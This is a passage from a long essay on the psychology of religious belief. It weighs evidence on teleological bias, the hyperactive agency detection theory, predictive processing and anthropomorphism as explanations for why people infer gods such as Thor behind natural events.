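In the Alzheimer's study, however, patients saw more purpose than healthy people did but were no more likely to presume a supernatural designer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*. People can therefore see purpose without presuming a designer, so an experimenter who wants to know whether they have a designer in mind has to ask them.

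### What a hurried reader might miss

Another objection concerns the wording of the sentences about nature. The ozone layer does protect the Earth from ultraviolet light, and birds do spread seeds that germinate. The phrase "in order to" makes the test sentences false. A hurried reader could notice that the two things are connected, pay little attention to how, and press "true". The same reader would still reject the control sentence about saltwater and waves, which have no such connection. Readers could therefore accept the test sentences more often than some of the false controls without any preference for purpose.

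Researchers could test whether people accept false purposes because they read carelessly by also showing them sentences that reverse cause and effect, such as "It rains because the streets get wet". If people under time pressure accepted these sentences as often as false purposes, careless reading would explain both.

Some evidence suggests that people's hurried judgments reflect their intuitive theories, and not only which words often go together. In *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, Shtulman and Legare (2020) had 134 undergraduates judge scientific statements as fast as they could. How often a statement's words occur together in ordinary language predicted the students' errors and delays. So did how well the statement fitted intuitive theories, such as the idea that matter is whatever one can see or touch, but this accounted for three to five times as much of the variation.

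That makes it unlikely that hurried judgements are mostly word association. It doesn't settle the objection about "in order to", because the statements were about things like whether air has weight, and a reader can miss how two ideas are connected even if the words for them rarely appear together.

### Results from China and elsewhere

Most of the people in these experiments grew up in countries with a long tradition of belief in a creator, so they could have learned from that tradition to look for purposes in nature. To test this, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, translated the hundred sentences into Mandarin and gave them to 105 students in Beijing. About half had at most 5.3 seconds for each sentence, and the rest had no time limit.

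Time pressure raised errors by 14 percentage points on the purpose sentences and by 6 on the control sentences. The dual-process claim predicts a larger rise for the purpose sentences, but the difference between the two rises was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Rottman and colleagues also mention successful replications with other American and Irish participants, and a failed, unpublished attempt of their own.

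The Chinese students accepted fewer false purposes overall than comparable Western participants in earlier studies, who had accepted more than half of them on average. Rottman and colleagues suggest a secular culture may teach people to suppress a tendency that everyone shares. But they compared people from separate studies who had read the sentences in different languages, and the Mandarin for "in order to" may imply a deliberate aim more strongly than the English does. Some of the students also came from a forestry university and may have known more than most people about moss, soil and trees.

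Rottman and colleagues use the same comparison to answer ojalehto and colleagues. Other research has found that Chinese adults pay more attention than Americans to relations between things. For example, they are more likely to group a monkey with a banana than with a panda. If accepting statements about purpose reflects an interest in relations, Chinese students should have accepted more of them, but they accepted fewer. This counts against a simple version of the relational account, but not much against the claim about the Maya and the Menominee, who know how particular plants and animals affect one another. Chinese students may group monkeys with bananas without having that kind of knowledge.

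The students' other results give the dual-process claim mixed support. Those who knew more biology and geoscience accepted fewer false purposes, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.30. Rottman and colleagues also gave them the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to resist reading the word. If people reject purposes by holding back a first response, those who did well on this task should have made fewer errors about purpose, but Stroop performance and these errors were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06). Knowledge seems to have mattered more than self-control, at least the kind this task measures.

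Culture makes a difference elsewhere too. Gil Diesendruck and Lital Haber found in 2009 that secular Jewish children in Israel were much less inclined than orthodox ones to explain animals and people by purposes. Quechua speakers in Peru accepted more explanations of this kind than Americans did. Researchers chose them partly because they farm, are more religious and have less schooling. These results could reflect a shared tendency that culture strengthens or weakens, or a habit that children learn from the adults around them, in societies that differ in how much they talk about purposes.

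### Coming first and seeming simple

The evidence for a default is better for purpose than for intention. Several groups of adults in three countries accepted more false explanations based on purpose when hurried, and children and people with dementia show the same tendency, as we would expect if purpose were a default. For ambiguous actions, Rosset got the opposite result from Hughes and colleagues with much the same manipulation. Even for purpose, a default in the strict sense would have to come to mind before other explanations, but the experiments mostly show that people fall back on explanations based on purpose when they lack the time or knowledge to evaluate those explanations.

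These researchers asked people whether a sentence was true or which of two answers was better, but none asked which explanation was simpler. An answer can come quickly without being simpler than the alternative. Shtulman and Legare mention that most people accept the sentence "cows drink milk" because they so often think of cows and milk together. The correct answer, that cows drink water, is just as simple.

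Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) suggest that purpose-based explanations may take less mental effort, since hurried people and less reflective people accept more of them. If people mistake that ease for simplicity, assuming purpose by default could make these explanations seem simpler. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to rate how simple each explanation seems, and see whether purpose-based explanations get higher ratings under time pressure.

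Even when people see a purpose in something, they need not think a mind intended it. They can accept that "the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it" without asking who wanted the Earth protected. In the same way, a villager could think that storms exist to water the crops without ever having heard of Thor.

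## The theory that people see agents that are not there

Someone alone in a house at night may hear a creak and think of a burglar before thinking of the floorboards. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that evolution made people prone to this kind of mistake, and that religion grew out of the tendency. The psychologist Justin Barrett developed the idea in a 2000 article and a 2004 book, and named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device, or HADD. If the theory is right, the villager may believe in Thor partly because he detects agents too readily. It would also help explain why Hume found so much superstition among sailors, who are often in danger.

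### Why false alarms might pay

An animal that hears a rustle in the grass can make two mistakes. It can run from the wind, which is a false alarm, or ignore a predator, which is a miss. A false alarm wastes a little energy, but a miss may be fatal. Ford, in *HADD its day*, compares this to choosing a smoke detector. Most people would rather own one that goes off when they burn toast than one that stays silent during a fire. Psychologists use the term error management for the idea that evolution favours the less harmful mistake, even if the animal then makes more mistakes in total.

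Let p be the probability that a predator caused the rustle, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An animal that runs pays F if there is no predator, so running costs (1 − p)F on average. An animal that stays pays M if there is one, so staying costs pM. Running is cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 99, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. Suppose predators cause two of every hundred rustles. Over a hundred rustles, an animal that always runs has 98 false alarms and loses 98 units. An animal that never runs misses two predators and loses 2 × 99 = 198 units. Always running is therefore better, even though most of the alarms are false.

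Guthrie and Barrett use this argument differently. Guthrie thinks that nearly everything people perceive is open to interpretation. "Perception is betting", he writes, and people bet on whatever would matter most if it were there, which is usually another person. According to Andersen (2017), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, this means that an agent is the first interpretation people try, in safe places as well as dangerous ones. Barrett expects the device to be most active when people are hunting or might be hunted themselves. In his version, it detects only that an agent is present, and mentalizing then supplies the agent's beliefs and desires.

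Barrett and Jonathan Lanman proposed in 2008 that people dismiss most false alarms, such as mistaking rustling leaves for an agent, but that some of the rest strengthen beliefs in spirits and gods that people have already learned from others.

### Running without believing

The arithmetic shows when an animal should run, but the animal need not believe anything false. It can correctly estimate the chance of a predator at 2 per cent and run anyway. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this point about error management in 2010. When one mistake would do more harm than the other, cautious action is justified, just as people insure their houses against fire without usually expecting one. But it takes a further argument to show that this difference in harm would also produce false beliefs.

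The further argument could be that brains cannot separate belief from caution. If an animal could run only when it thought a predator was more likely than not, a false belief would be useful. To run at the right times, the animal would have to overestimate the odds of a predator by a factor of M/F, or 99 in the example. A true chance of 2 per cent would then seem like 67 per cent.

But the same belief would make its other decisions worse. A hunter with a single spear who overestimated the odds this much would throw it at bushes moving in the wind. Andersen similarly asks how HADD could detect so many agents and still be accurate enough for groups of people to hunt large game together. Perhaps the overestimate affects only the decision to run, but then it is hard to see how it could lead to a lasting belief in a god.

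Willard and Russell-Wilks make a related objection. If the alarm exists to get people away from danger, they should simply run when it goes off. Working out what the unseen agent thinks and wants takes effort and attention, and would slow them down. Someone who runs from a clap of thunder has reacted as the theory predicts without forming any view about who caused it.

### Faces in clouds and toast

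People certainly see some things that are not there, such as faces in clouds, cars and slices of toast. In some experiments, they have reported faces in 30 to 40 per cent of pictures that contained only random noise. Guthrie's title refers to this tendency, and Hume wrote about people seeing faces in the moon.

These impressions don't last long. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite work by Susan Wardle and colleagues (2020), who recorded people's brain activity as they looked at objects that seem to have faces. At first, the brain responded to these objects somewhat as it does to real faces, but within about 250 milliseconds it was responding to them as ordinary objects. An impression that brief may be enough to make somebody jump, which is all that a predator alarm has to do, but it is too short to account for a lifelong belief.

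A face is also not enough to make people think something has a mind. Dolls have realistic faces, yet even small children know they are not alive. And people readily treat the weather as if it had moods, although it has no face or body. Seeing a face in a storm cloud and thinking the storm is angry are therefore separate mistakes, and people can make either one without the other.

### Frightening people in the laboratory

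If HADD evolved to protect people from predators, frightened people should report more agents that aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 people, mostly students in Amsterdam. They tried to frighten people with photographs of snakes and guns, a harsh piece of music by Krzysztof Penderecki, or a virtual-reality walk through a dark basement.

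In four experiments, people watched a cloud of moving dots and said whether some of them formed a walking person. In another, based on Heider and Simmel's film, they said whether geometric shapes were moving intentionally. In the last, they listened for a voice in white noise. None of the threats made people more likely to report an agent or an intention. In virtual reality, people felt more anxious in the basement than in a neutral desert scene (2.82 versus 1.80 on a five-point scale), but if anything they heard more voices in the desert.

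The experiments also measured people's overall bias, with or without a threat. An unbiased person misses agents that are present about as often as they report agents that are absent. In the five experiments with walkers and voices, people missed agents more often than they reported absent ones. They still reported an agent in about 26 per cent of the trials without one, but anyone makes mistakes on a hard task. A hyperactive device should produce more false alarms than misses.

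The experiment with shapes was the exception, since people leaned very slightly towards seeing intention. They saw it in 96 per cent of the clips that showed intentional movement, 10 per cent of those that showed shapes bouncing off each other mechanically, and 55 per cent of those that showed random movement. The last figure may be weaker support for HADD than it looks, because the randomly moving shapes could not touch each other, so viewers may reasonably have thought that the shapes were avoiding collisions.

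Maij and colleagues acknowledge that their threats may have been too weak. In the one experiment that checked, people found the pictures of guns and snakes no more frightening than the comparison pictures, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches. The threats were also unrelated to the agents people were looking for, since a photograph of a snake gives no reason to expect a person made of dots.

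Participants also lost nothing by missing an agent, although the theory depends on misses being worse than false alarms. McKay suggested to Maij and colleagues that this could be an advantage. If misses had carried a penalty, sensible people would have said "yes" when in doubt, whether or not evolution had given them a bias. An experimenter can tell a built-in bias from ordinary caution only when the two mistakes have equal consequences.

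### Studies that found an effect of threat

Other researchers have found some effects of fear. In a 2012 study by Jesse Prinz and Angelika Seidel, people listening to frightening music were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake. Robert Hoskin and colleagues reported in 2014 that threatening pictures led people with anxious personalities to hear more speech that wasn't there, though there was no such effect across all participants. In a survey by Kirsten Barnes and Nicholas Gibson, people who described encounters with ghosts and similar beings often said the place had been threatening and hard to make out.

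In 2015, Wieteke Nieuwboer and colleagues found that people attributed more intention to threatening events, such as a volcanic eruption, than to harmless ones, such as a sunset. This is close to the villager's case, because the events were natural and involved no hidden figure to detect. But an eruption also differs from a sunset in other ways, such as being sudden and unusual. Michiel van Elk, who had helped run the Amsterdam experiments, reported in 2021 that threat did increase false detections in virtual reality.

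Szymanek and colleagues thought these results were still hard to interpret because the threat was usually separate from the agents, so they ran an experiment in which the agents themselves were the threat. Participants spent five minutes walking through a dark, foggy forest in virtual reality and pressed a button whenever they noticed one of the beings that supposedly lived there. Recorded instructions told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and were meant to make both groups expect the same number of beings. There were no beings in the forest, so every press was a false alarm.

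The analysis included 199 people, and about 65 per cent of them pressed the button at least once. Those who expected hostile beings pressed it 4.89 times on average, and the others 3.08 times. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). The averages depend heavily on a few people who pressed very often, including one who pressed 61 times, though leaving that person out made no real difference to the test result.

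Hostility may still have an effect, because a second test by Szymanek and colleagues could not rule out one large enough to matter. People who reported more anxiety also pressed the button more often (a correlation of 0.24). But they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so hearing strange beings may have made them anxious.

People's descriptions of the beings suggest how the false alarms arose. Most had heard something but seen nothing, and some realised that they had mistaken their own virtual footsteps for somebody else's. Several people in the hostile group imagined predators or Slenderman, a monster from internet horror stories, while people in the other group mentioned forest fairies and "shy and harmless" creatures. The instructions may have affected what kind of being people imagined more than how many they noticed.

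Even a clear effect of threat would not establish that HADD exists. Szymanek and van Elk (2024), in *Testing the enactive model of agency detection*, point out that people might also notice more agents because a racing heart prepares the body for danger. They add that most experiments tell people to look for agents, but people don't encounter predators that way. A more realistic experiment would have people do a task such as gathering fruit in a place where something might attack them.

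The published studies may also make the theory look better supported than it is. As a doctoral student, Ford looked for a link between religious belief and sensitivity to agents and found none. When Aiyana Willard gave a conference talk about similar failures, several researchers told her they had also found nothing. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so nobody knows how many such failures there have been.

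### Expectation and poor evidence

Andersen proposes a different explanation, based on predictive processing (also called predictive coding). This theory holds that the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the senses and revises its guesses when they fail. In doing so, it roughly follows Bayes' rule, combining how probable each cause was beforehand with how well that cause explains the evidence. In fog or darkness, many causes explain the evidence about equally well, so the brain relies mostly on what it expected.

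Andersen's example is a person whose shoe bumps into something at night. In a snake pit, it will probably feel like a snake, and in a quarry, like a stone. Suppose that nine out of ten things on the floor of the pit are snakes, and that a snake and a stone feel the same through a shoe. After the bump, the chance of a snake is still 90 per cent. Now suppose the person switches on a torch, and what they see is a thousand times more likely if the thing is a stone than if it is a snake. The odds change from nine to one in favour of a snake to about 111 to one against. The person made no special assumption about agents in either case.

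On this account, people should see agents that aren't there mainly when they expect agents and can't see or hear well. Andersen and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a virtual forest that contained no beings, a method Szymanek and colleagues later adapted. People led to expect many beings reported far more than people who expected few. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but much less than expectation did.

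Some participants may have pressed the button because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, since telling people that a forest is full of beings could change what they are willing to report as well as what they perceive. But in a study of voices in noise, which Willard and Russell-Wilks describe, people who expected many voices heard some that weren't there, and people who expected few missed some that were. The researchers found no general tendency to hear too many. A device that always erred towards detecting agents would not explain why low expectations made people miss voices that were there.

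Expectation seems to have had a similar effect in experiments on religious experience. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that about 80 per cent of people sense an invisible presence when they wear a helmet that applies weak magnetic fields to the sides of the head. In 2005, a Swedish team led by Pehr Granqvist borrowed the equipment and compared people whose helmet was on with people whose helmet was off. The magnetic field made no difference, but suggestible people reported more unusual experiences. Persinger objected that the team had used the equipment wrongly, and they replied that he had approved the settings. Andersen and colleagues later told people that a helmet would make them sense a presence, and some did, although the helmet could not cause this.

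In an example from Willard that Ford quotes, a bump in the night may suggest a burglar to someone in a house and a bear to someone camping in the Canadian wilderness. But a skier who hears an unexpected noise in the mountains should think of an avalanche. The example also weakens the evolutionary argument for HADD, because missing an avalanche can be as fatal as missing a bear. If missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, evolution would favour a readiness to notice any serious danger, whether or not an agent caused it.

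Andersen suggests an experiment to help separate the theories. Some people would look for agents in an empty virtual landscape, and others would look for tumbleweed or falling rocks. If HADD causes the false alarms, poor visibility should increase them only for people looking for agents. If expectation causes them, people looking for tumbleweed or rocks should also have more false alarms when visibility is poor.

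### Whether HADD can be saved

The two theories are less opposed than they appear. In a reply published with Andersen's article, Egil Asprem argues that some expectations could be innate. If the brain only learned what to expect and tried to avoid surprises, people could sit in a dark, quiet cave and have none. They don't, presumably because evolution has given them some expectations that a cave would not meet. Evolution might also have given them a high expectation of agents, at least for certain sights and sounds, in which case HADD would be part of a predictive brain.

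Guthrie also thinks that the theories are compatible. He replies to Andersen that recognising people correctly is so valuable that the habit of seeing them persists despite frequent mistakes. Experimenters could test this by having people walk through the same empty forest again and again. False alarms that come from learned expectations should fade as those expectations do, but a bias like the one Guthrie proposes should keep producing some, however often people find that nobody is there.

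The evidence doesn't suggest a strong innate expectation of agents. When people judge whether a blurred picture shows a face or a house, they don't choose the face more often as the picture gets harder to make out. Participants in these experiments saw equal numbers of faces and houses, and may have learned to expect that. But if a few minutes of practice can cancel an innate bias, the bias is unlikely to have much influence on what adults believe about the weather.

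Atkinson also defended HADD, arguing in 2024 that critics have confused the claim that it helped to bring about religion with the claim that it helps to maintain religious people's beliefs now. Atkinson thinks that researchers have rejected HADD because of evidence about the second claim, and that error management still supports both. A study of modern students can't show directly what happened when people first began to believe in gods. It might find no connection between false alarms and belief even if false alarms once gave people the idea of spirits.

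Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers always knew the two claims were different. They think researchers turned to the claim about maintaining belief because they had failed to find the bias and hoped to rescue something from the theory. They also point out that both claims depend on people detecting too many agents. If people don't have that tendency, it can't have started religion or helped maintain it.

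This reply seems right as long as the tendency is meant to be a lasting feature of human perception, as HADD's defenders usually say. Atkinson could drop the claim of a bias and suggest that ordinary mistakes were enough, since even an unbiased person will sometimes take the wind for footsteps. But then, as Willard and Russell-Wilks say, the interesting question is why people turn a few of these mistakes into spirits and forget the rest. They think the answer is people's need for explanations, and would replace HADD with a theory based on that need.

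### The argument without HADD

None of the four premises of Yudkowsky's argument is that people detect too many agents. The first is only about having the concept of an agent, and a person can understand "someone is there" immediately but still want good evidence before believing it. The students in Amsterdam easily understood what a walking person or a human voice was, although they tended to say that none was present. The villager may therefore find Thor simpler than the physics whether or not HADD exists.

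Even if HADD did exist, it would add little to the argument. A walker who mistakes a boulder for a bear thinks he sees a bear, rather than judging that a bear is the simpler explanation. The villager sees lightning, which is really there, and asks what caused it. Many gods have no visible body, so nobody could mistake a shape in the bushes for one, and people must come to believe in them some other way.

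If HADD is wrong, we lose a different argument against Thor, that people believe in gods because evolution made them too quick to sense agents. If evolution had done that, a feeling that someone is present would be weak evidence, because people would often feel it when alone. Without a general bias, such feelings deserve somewhat more trust, and a camper who thinks she hears an animal outside the tent may well be right.

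The predictive-processing account gives a narrower reason for doubt. A villager who grew up with stories about Thor expects to meet him in a storm, where it is hard to tell one sound from another. If he hears a voice in the thunder, he would probably have heard it whether or not Thor was there. The experience may strengthen his belief and that of villagers who hear about it, but it adds little evidence beyond the stories.

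## Minds as explanations for what is otherwise unexplained

Drivers seldom wonder what a car wants until it won't start. Then they may plead or get angry with it, as the psychologist Nicholas Epley points out in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Willard and Russell-Wilks, who reject HADD, think people come to believe in gods in a similar way, when something important happens that they want to explain or influence and they know of no mechanism that would help. On this view, the villager believes in an angry god because it is the best explanation he has for why the storm came, not because he mistook a noise in the storm for a person.

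### When people see minds in things

Hume saw a universal tendency to find human qualities in things. Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argue in *On seeing human* (2007) that people do this at some times and not others, depending on three factors. They do it more when a thing readily brings human beings to mind, as a machine with a face or a voice does. They also do it more when they want to explain, predict or control what the thing does, a wish psychologists call effectance motivation, and when they want company.

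The evidence linking loneliness to anthropomorphism has weakened. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its sleepy owner. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the study with a large sample and found no robust link. In a reply to reviewers on Peer Community In, they add that many answers were at the bottom of the scale and that different measures of anthropomorphism were only weakly related. The second problem could affect other experiments that use these measures.

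### Gadgets that misbehave

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether people attribute more of a mind to things they can't predict, in *Making sense by making sentient*. Waytz (2013) describes the experiments in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. In the first, people who reported more frequent computer malfunctions also attributed more of a mind to their computers. In three others, people attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. People also showed more activity in brain regions associated with mentalizing when they thought about the unpredictable ones.

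Something other than the wish for an explanation may have caused these results. People are less predictable than toasters, so an erratic gadget may simply resemble a person more closely. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Everyone watched videos of a robot, but some people received money for predicting what it would do, and they rated it as more humanlike than the others did. The money gave them a reason to understand the robot without changing how it behaved. But it may also have made them watch more closely and notice humanlike details that the others missed.

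Waytz also describes a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson with marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people who had no control over it did so significantly more often. This fits the idea that people appeal to minds when they lack another explanation, since those who controlled the magnet already knew why the marbles moved.

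In another experiment, people watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively. Afterwards they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described as human. Waytz notes that this feeling could be an illusion, and asks whether treating a chess computer as a person would make someone more likely to beat it. It may well help, because the program does choose moves that help it to win. An alarm clock with a loose wire has no such goal, so treating it as moody probably wouldn't improve anyone's predictions.

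### Explaining a storm and preventing the next one

Willard and Russell-Wilks base their theory of gods mainly on people's familiarity with human minds and their wish to explain and influence events, and less on loneliness. Their main example is the weather, which people depend on but find hard to predict. People would rather have any explanation than none, so when they can't think of a mechanism for a storm, they fall back on the familiar explanation that somebody thought, wanted or felt something. This explanation also gives them a way to try to influence the weather. If a being's anger caused the storm, keeping him happy might prevent another, so people start to work out what would make him happy.

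The villager may give Thor feelings as well as goals partly because he wants to influence him. To explain why a thunderbolt hit a house, the villager needs only an agent who was aiming at it. To protect his own house, he also has to know what offends and pleases Thor.

However, the wish for influence is not enough to produce a god. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported that pigeons developed something like superstitions while trying to find out which of their actions made food appear, but they presumably did not think an unseen being was sending it. Willard and Russell-Wilks therefore combine the wish to find causes with a tendency to think of causes as minds.

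A belief in spirits could last even if it is false. Suppose people think that a spirit sends disease to dirty houses. They clean their houses and fewer of them fall ill, which they take as evidence that the spirit exists and likes cleanliness. Even a useless ritual can seem to work, because storms end and people often recover without it.

Some studies found that people believed more strongly in a controlling God after thinking about times when they had lacked control. But *‘God of the Gaps’* (van Elk, 2025) reports that attempts to repeat such studies have often had mixed or null results. Being unable to control something also differs from being unable to predict it. Nobody can control the tides, but a fisherman with a tide table can predict when they will turn without appealing to a sea god.

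### Storms, wars and thefts in 114 societies

If people assume minds are at work where they lack other explanations, they should invoke gods and spirits mostly to explain events that nobody visibly caused. Joshua Jackson and colleagues tested this using ethnographers' records of 114 nonindustrial societies from the eighteenth to the twentieth century. They describe the results in *God of the Gaps*, published in Behavioral Scientist.

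| Event | Kind | Societies with a supernatural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Natural | 96% |
| Food scarcity | Natural | 92% |
| Natural hazards | Natural | 90% |
| Murder | Social | 82% |
| Warfare | Social | 67% |
| Theft | Social | 26% |

All but one of the societies had a supernatural explanation for at least one natural phenomenon. The Kapauku of what is now Indonesia, for example, attributed earthquakes to a mythical beast thumping its tail.

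The survey found that explanations by a god or spirit were less common for wars and murders than for natural events. If people explained every event this way unless they had learned otherwise, such explanations should be about equally common for both kinds of event. They might even be more common for wars and murders, which make people think about intentions anyway. Jackson and colleagues think the difference arises because a war or a theft already has people behind it, so nobody needs to suppose another agent. They mention a similar finding about a family who die in a flood. People are more likely to see God's hand in the deaths if a dam breaks by itself than if a worker deliberately releases the water.

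The same difference between earthquakes and thefts would also arise if people always looked for some mind behind an event and thought of a god only when no human was available. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need natural events that people already find easy to explain, such as water running downhill, and none of the six kinds of event in the table is like that. People should see spirits behind such events if they look for a mind behind everything, but not if they turn to minds only when they lack a mechanism.

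The percentages also include supernatural explanations that involve no mind. The Thonga had a medicine that was supposed to ferment through a hole in its container when war was coming. Willard and Russell-Wilks give the example of karma, which can explain good and bad fortune without anyone deciding who deserves it. Each figure is the share of societies in which an ethnographer recorded such an explanation, which may not reflect how often people there used it.

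Supernatural explanations of social events were more common in larger and more urbanised societies. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a thief or murderer is harder to identify where most people are strangers, which would leave more crimes for people to explain by spirits and witches. But they also suggest that larger societies may have more religious specialists, who earn their living by offering to influence such events.

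### When a crude explanation predicts better

So far, positing a god has looked like a way of coping with ignorance. Lightner and Hagen, in *All Models Are Wrong, and Some Are Religious* (2022), argue that it can also be a sensible way to make predictions. Their argument uses the bias-variance trade-off from statistics.

A model can predict badly because it is too crude to match what really happens, and statisticians call this kind of error bias. It can also predict badly because the few observations used to fit it were unusual. The amount by which a model's predictions would change from one set of observations to another is its variance. Leaving aside random variation that no model could predict,

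average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a coast has 9 storms in an average spring or autumn and 11 in an average summer or winter. The actual number varies independently from season to season with a variance of 16, so it is typically about four above or below the average. One fisherman keeps a separate average for each of the four seasons. Another uses a single average for all four.

After *n* years, the detailed model has *n* observations for each season, so its variance is 16/*n*, and it has no bias. The crude model is always wrong by one storm, since the true overall average is 10, so its squared bias is 1. But it pools four times as many observations, so its variance is 4/*n*.

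| Years of records | Error of the crude model | Error of the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 48 | 1 + 0.08 = 1.08 | 0.33 |

For the first eleven years, the fisherman with the false model makes better predictions. After the twelfth, the one who distinguishes the seasons does.

Lightner and Hagen think that explanations in terms of gods and spirits often work like the crude model. When a process is complicated and hidden, and people have seen little of it, they do well to start with a simple explanation that leaves out most details. After a few bad storms, a fisherman who thinks "the sea is in a bad mood this year" will expect more and stay near the shore. That could be a good decision even though the sea has no moods.

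But the sea's mood helps him only because it is one quantity he can estimate from a few storms. "This is a stormy year" would lead him to the same decisions without assuming a mind. An explanation by a mind can also be too flexible to guide decisions, as with Heinlein's witch. The trade-off therefore supports crude explanations when data are scarce, and supports minds only when people's claims about them lead to a few definite predictions.

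Lightner and Hagen also suggest that ideas Western observers call supernatural may be little different from other abstract ideas. English speakers can say that inflation has attacked the foundations of the economy, a metaphor Waytz mentions, without believing that inflation is a hostile creature. An ethnographer who didn't know English well might report that they do believe this. If ethnographers made the same kind of mistake in some of the 114 societies, the survey counted some figures of speech as beliefs in gods.

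### Gods as hidden causes

In 2024, Francesco Rigoli and J. Lennon proposed a related theory, which van Elk describes and criticises. They think people infer gods the way statisticians infer causes they can't observe. People predict an event from the causes they know about, and if the outcome is very different, they may attribute the difference to a hidden cause. A farmer who expects an average harvest and gets an enormous one might suppose that a god helped.

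Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose that the farmer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a god helping in any given year. A harvest this large has a 2 per cent chance without help and a 40 per cent chance with it. After the harvest, the probability that a god helped is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.04 / 0.058 ≈ 0.69

A neighbour who had put the chance of help at one in ten thousand would make the same calculation and end up at about 0.2 per cent. The surprising harvest therefore convinces the farmer only because he already took the god seriously. The calculation does not explain why he did so, or why he considered a god instead of an unknown property of the soil. Explaining that requires something like the familiarity of human minds.

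In Rigoli and Lennon's account, a god is an extra cause that the farmer adds to the rain and the seed. In Lightner and Hagen's account, a spirit can take the place of details that nobody knows. Adding a cause makes a theory more complicated, while leaving out details makes it simpler. Real beliefs may include both kinds of explanation.

Van Elk mainly worries that the theory could explain anything. If a prophecy fails, believers can say that they misunderstood the date or that another god intervened, and the theory allows for both. It needs to predict when people will not explain a surprise by invoking a god. Van Elk suggests testing whether societies in less predictable environments expect more divine intervention, and whether those that consult oracles more often have more gods.

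Another objection is that surprise may not come before religious belief. Several earlier theories held that religion prevents surprise, because someone who believes in a divine plan can fit almost any event into it. Van Elk thinks surprise and belief probably influence each other. People may infer a god from a strange harvest, and their belief may then make later harvests less surprising.

### Where mechanisms replace minds

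On all of these accounts, people should rely less on gods once they have other explanations. Willard and Russell-Wilks think this happened with the weather and with disease, which people around the world now mostly attribute to germs. Their example is rainmaking in China, which Hong, Slingerland and Henrich studied in 2023. People gave up the rituals because it no longer seemed plausible that a ritual could affect rain, not because somebody had shown that the rituals failed. They had learned a different view of what causes rain, largely from other people.

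Most people who changed their minds probably didn't understand the new mechanism well. Many probably couldn't have explained how a cloud produces rain, just as their ancestors couldn't have explained how the Dragon King did. The new explanation, which involved no mind, persuaded them because it had become widely accepted. This fits the third premise, which ties simplicity to familiar concepts. "It was electricity" is as short as "Thor was angry", and to someone who grew up with light switches, it may seem just as simple.

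People sometimes attribute an event to a mind even when they know its physical cause. In the 1930s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on some people. They already knew that termites had caused the collapse, but they wanted to know why the granary had fallen at that moment and on those people.

Termites explain why the granary fell, and some ordinary reason, such as a wish for shade, would explain why those people were under it. Neither explains why the two things happened together, which a Western observer would call a coincidence. A witch who wanted to hurt those people would account for both events. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and a witch replaces two unrelated causes with one. This may make witchcraft attractive even to someone who knows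 that termites can bring down a granary.

People in industrial countries also combine the two kinds of explanation. Davoodi and Lombrozo, in *Scientific and Religious Explanations, Together and Apart*, describe a study in which over 350 American adults answered questions about life and death, and over 600 others classified the answers. On why natural disasters happen, about 75 per cent of the classifications were "scientific" and 12 per cent "religious". On what happens after we die, 35 per cent were scientific and 40 per cent religious. Across all the questions, about a tenth were "both". One person wrote that disasters result from a long chain of earlier events, but that God set the chain in motion.

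Willard and Russell-Wilks would say that religion remains where mechanisms give no satisfying answer to questions such as why an illness struck one person and not another. Davoodi and Lombrozo suggest that religion may also remain because people see science as better suited to finding out what is true and religion as better suited to other purposes, such as comfort or a sense of meaning, though the two overlap. If so, some explanations that appeal to a mind would survive even if science filled every gap, because people don't use them only to fill gaps.

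### Easy to say, hard to work out

Willard and Russell-Wilks argued against HADD that reasoning about minds takes effort. A mind can still be a simple explanation for someone looking for an easy answer, because stating an explanation takes less effort than reasoning with it. The villager can say without effort that Thor was angry, but has to work much harder to figure out what made him angry, whether he knows who did it and whether a goat would satisfy him.

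People seem to find it easy to explain things by appealing to a mind. Heider and Simmel's viewers readily explained the movements of cardboard shapes this way. People who had written about a robot or an alarm clock as if it were human felt that they understood it better, although nobody had checked whether they did. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues claim that people rely on mental states especially when they are too distracted to think of more elaborate causes. But their evidence comes from studies of purpose-based explanations, which people can accept without thinking about anybody's mind.

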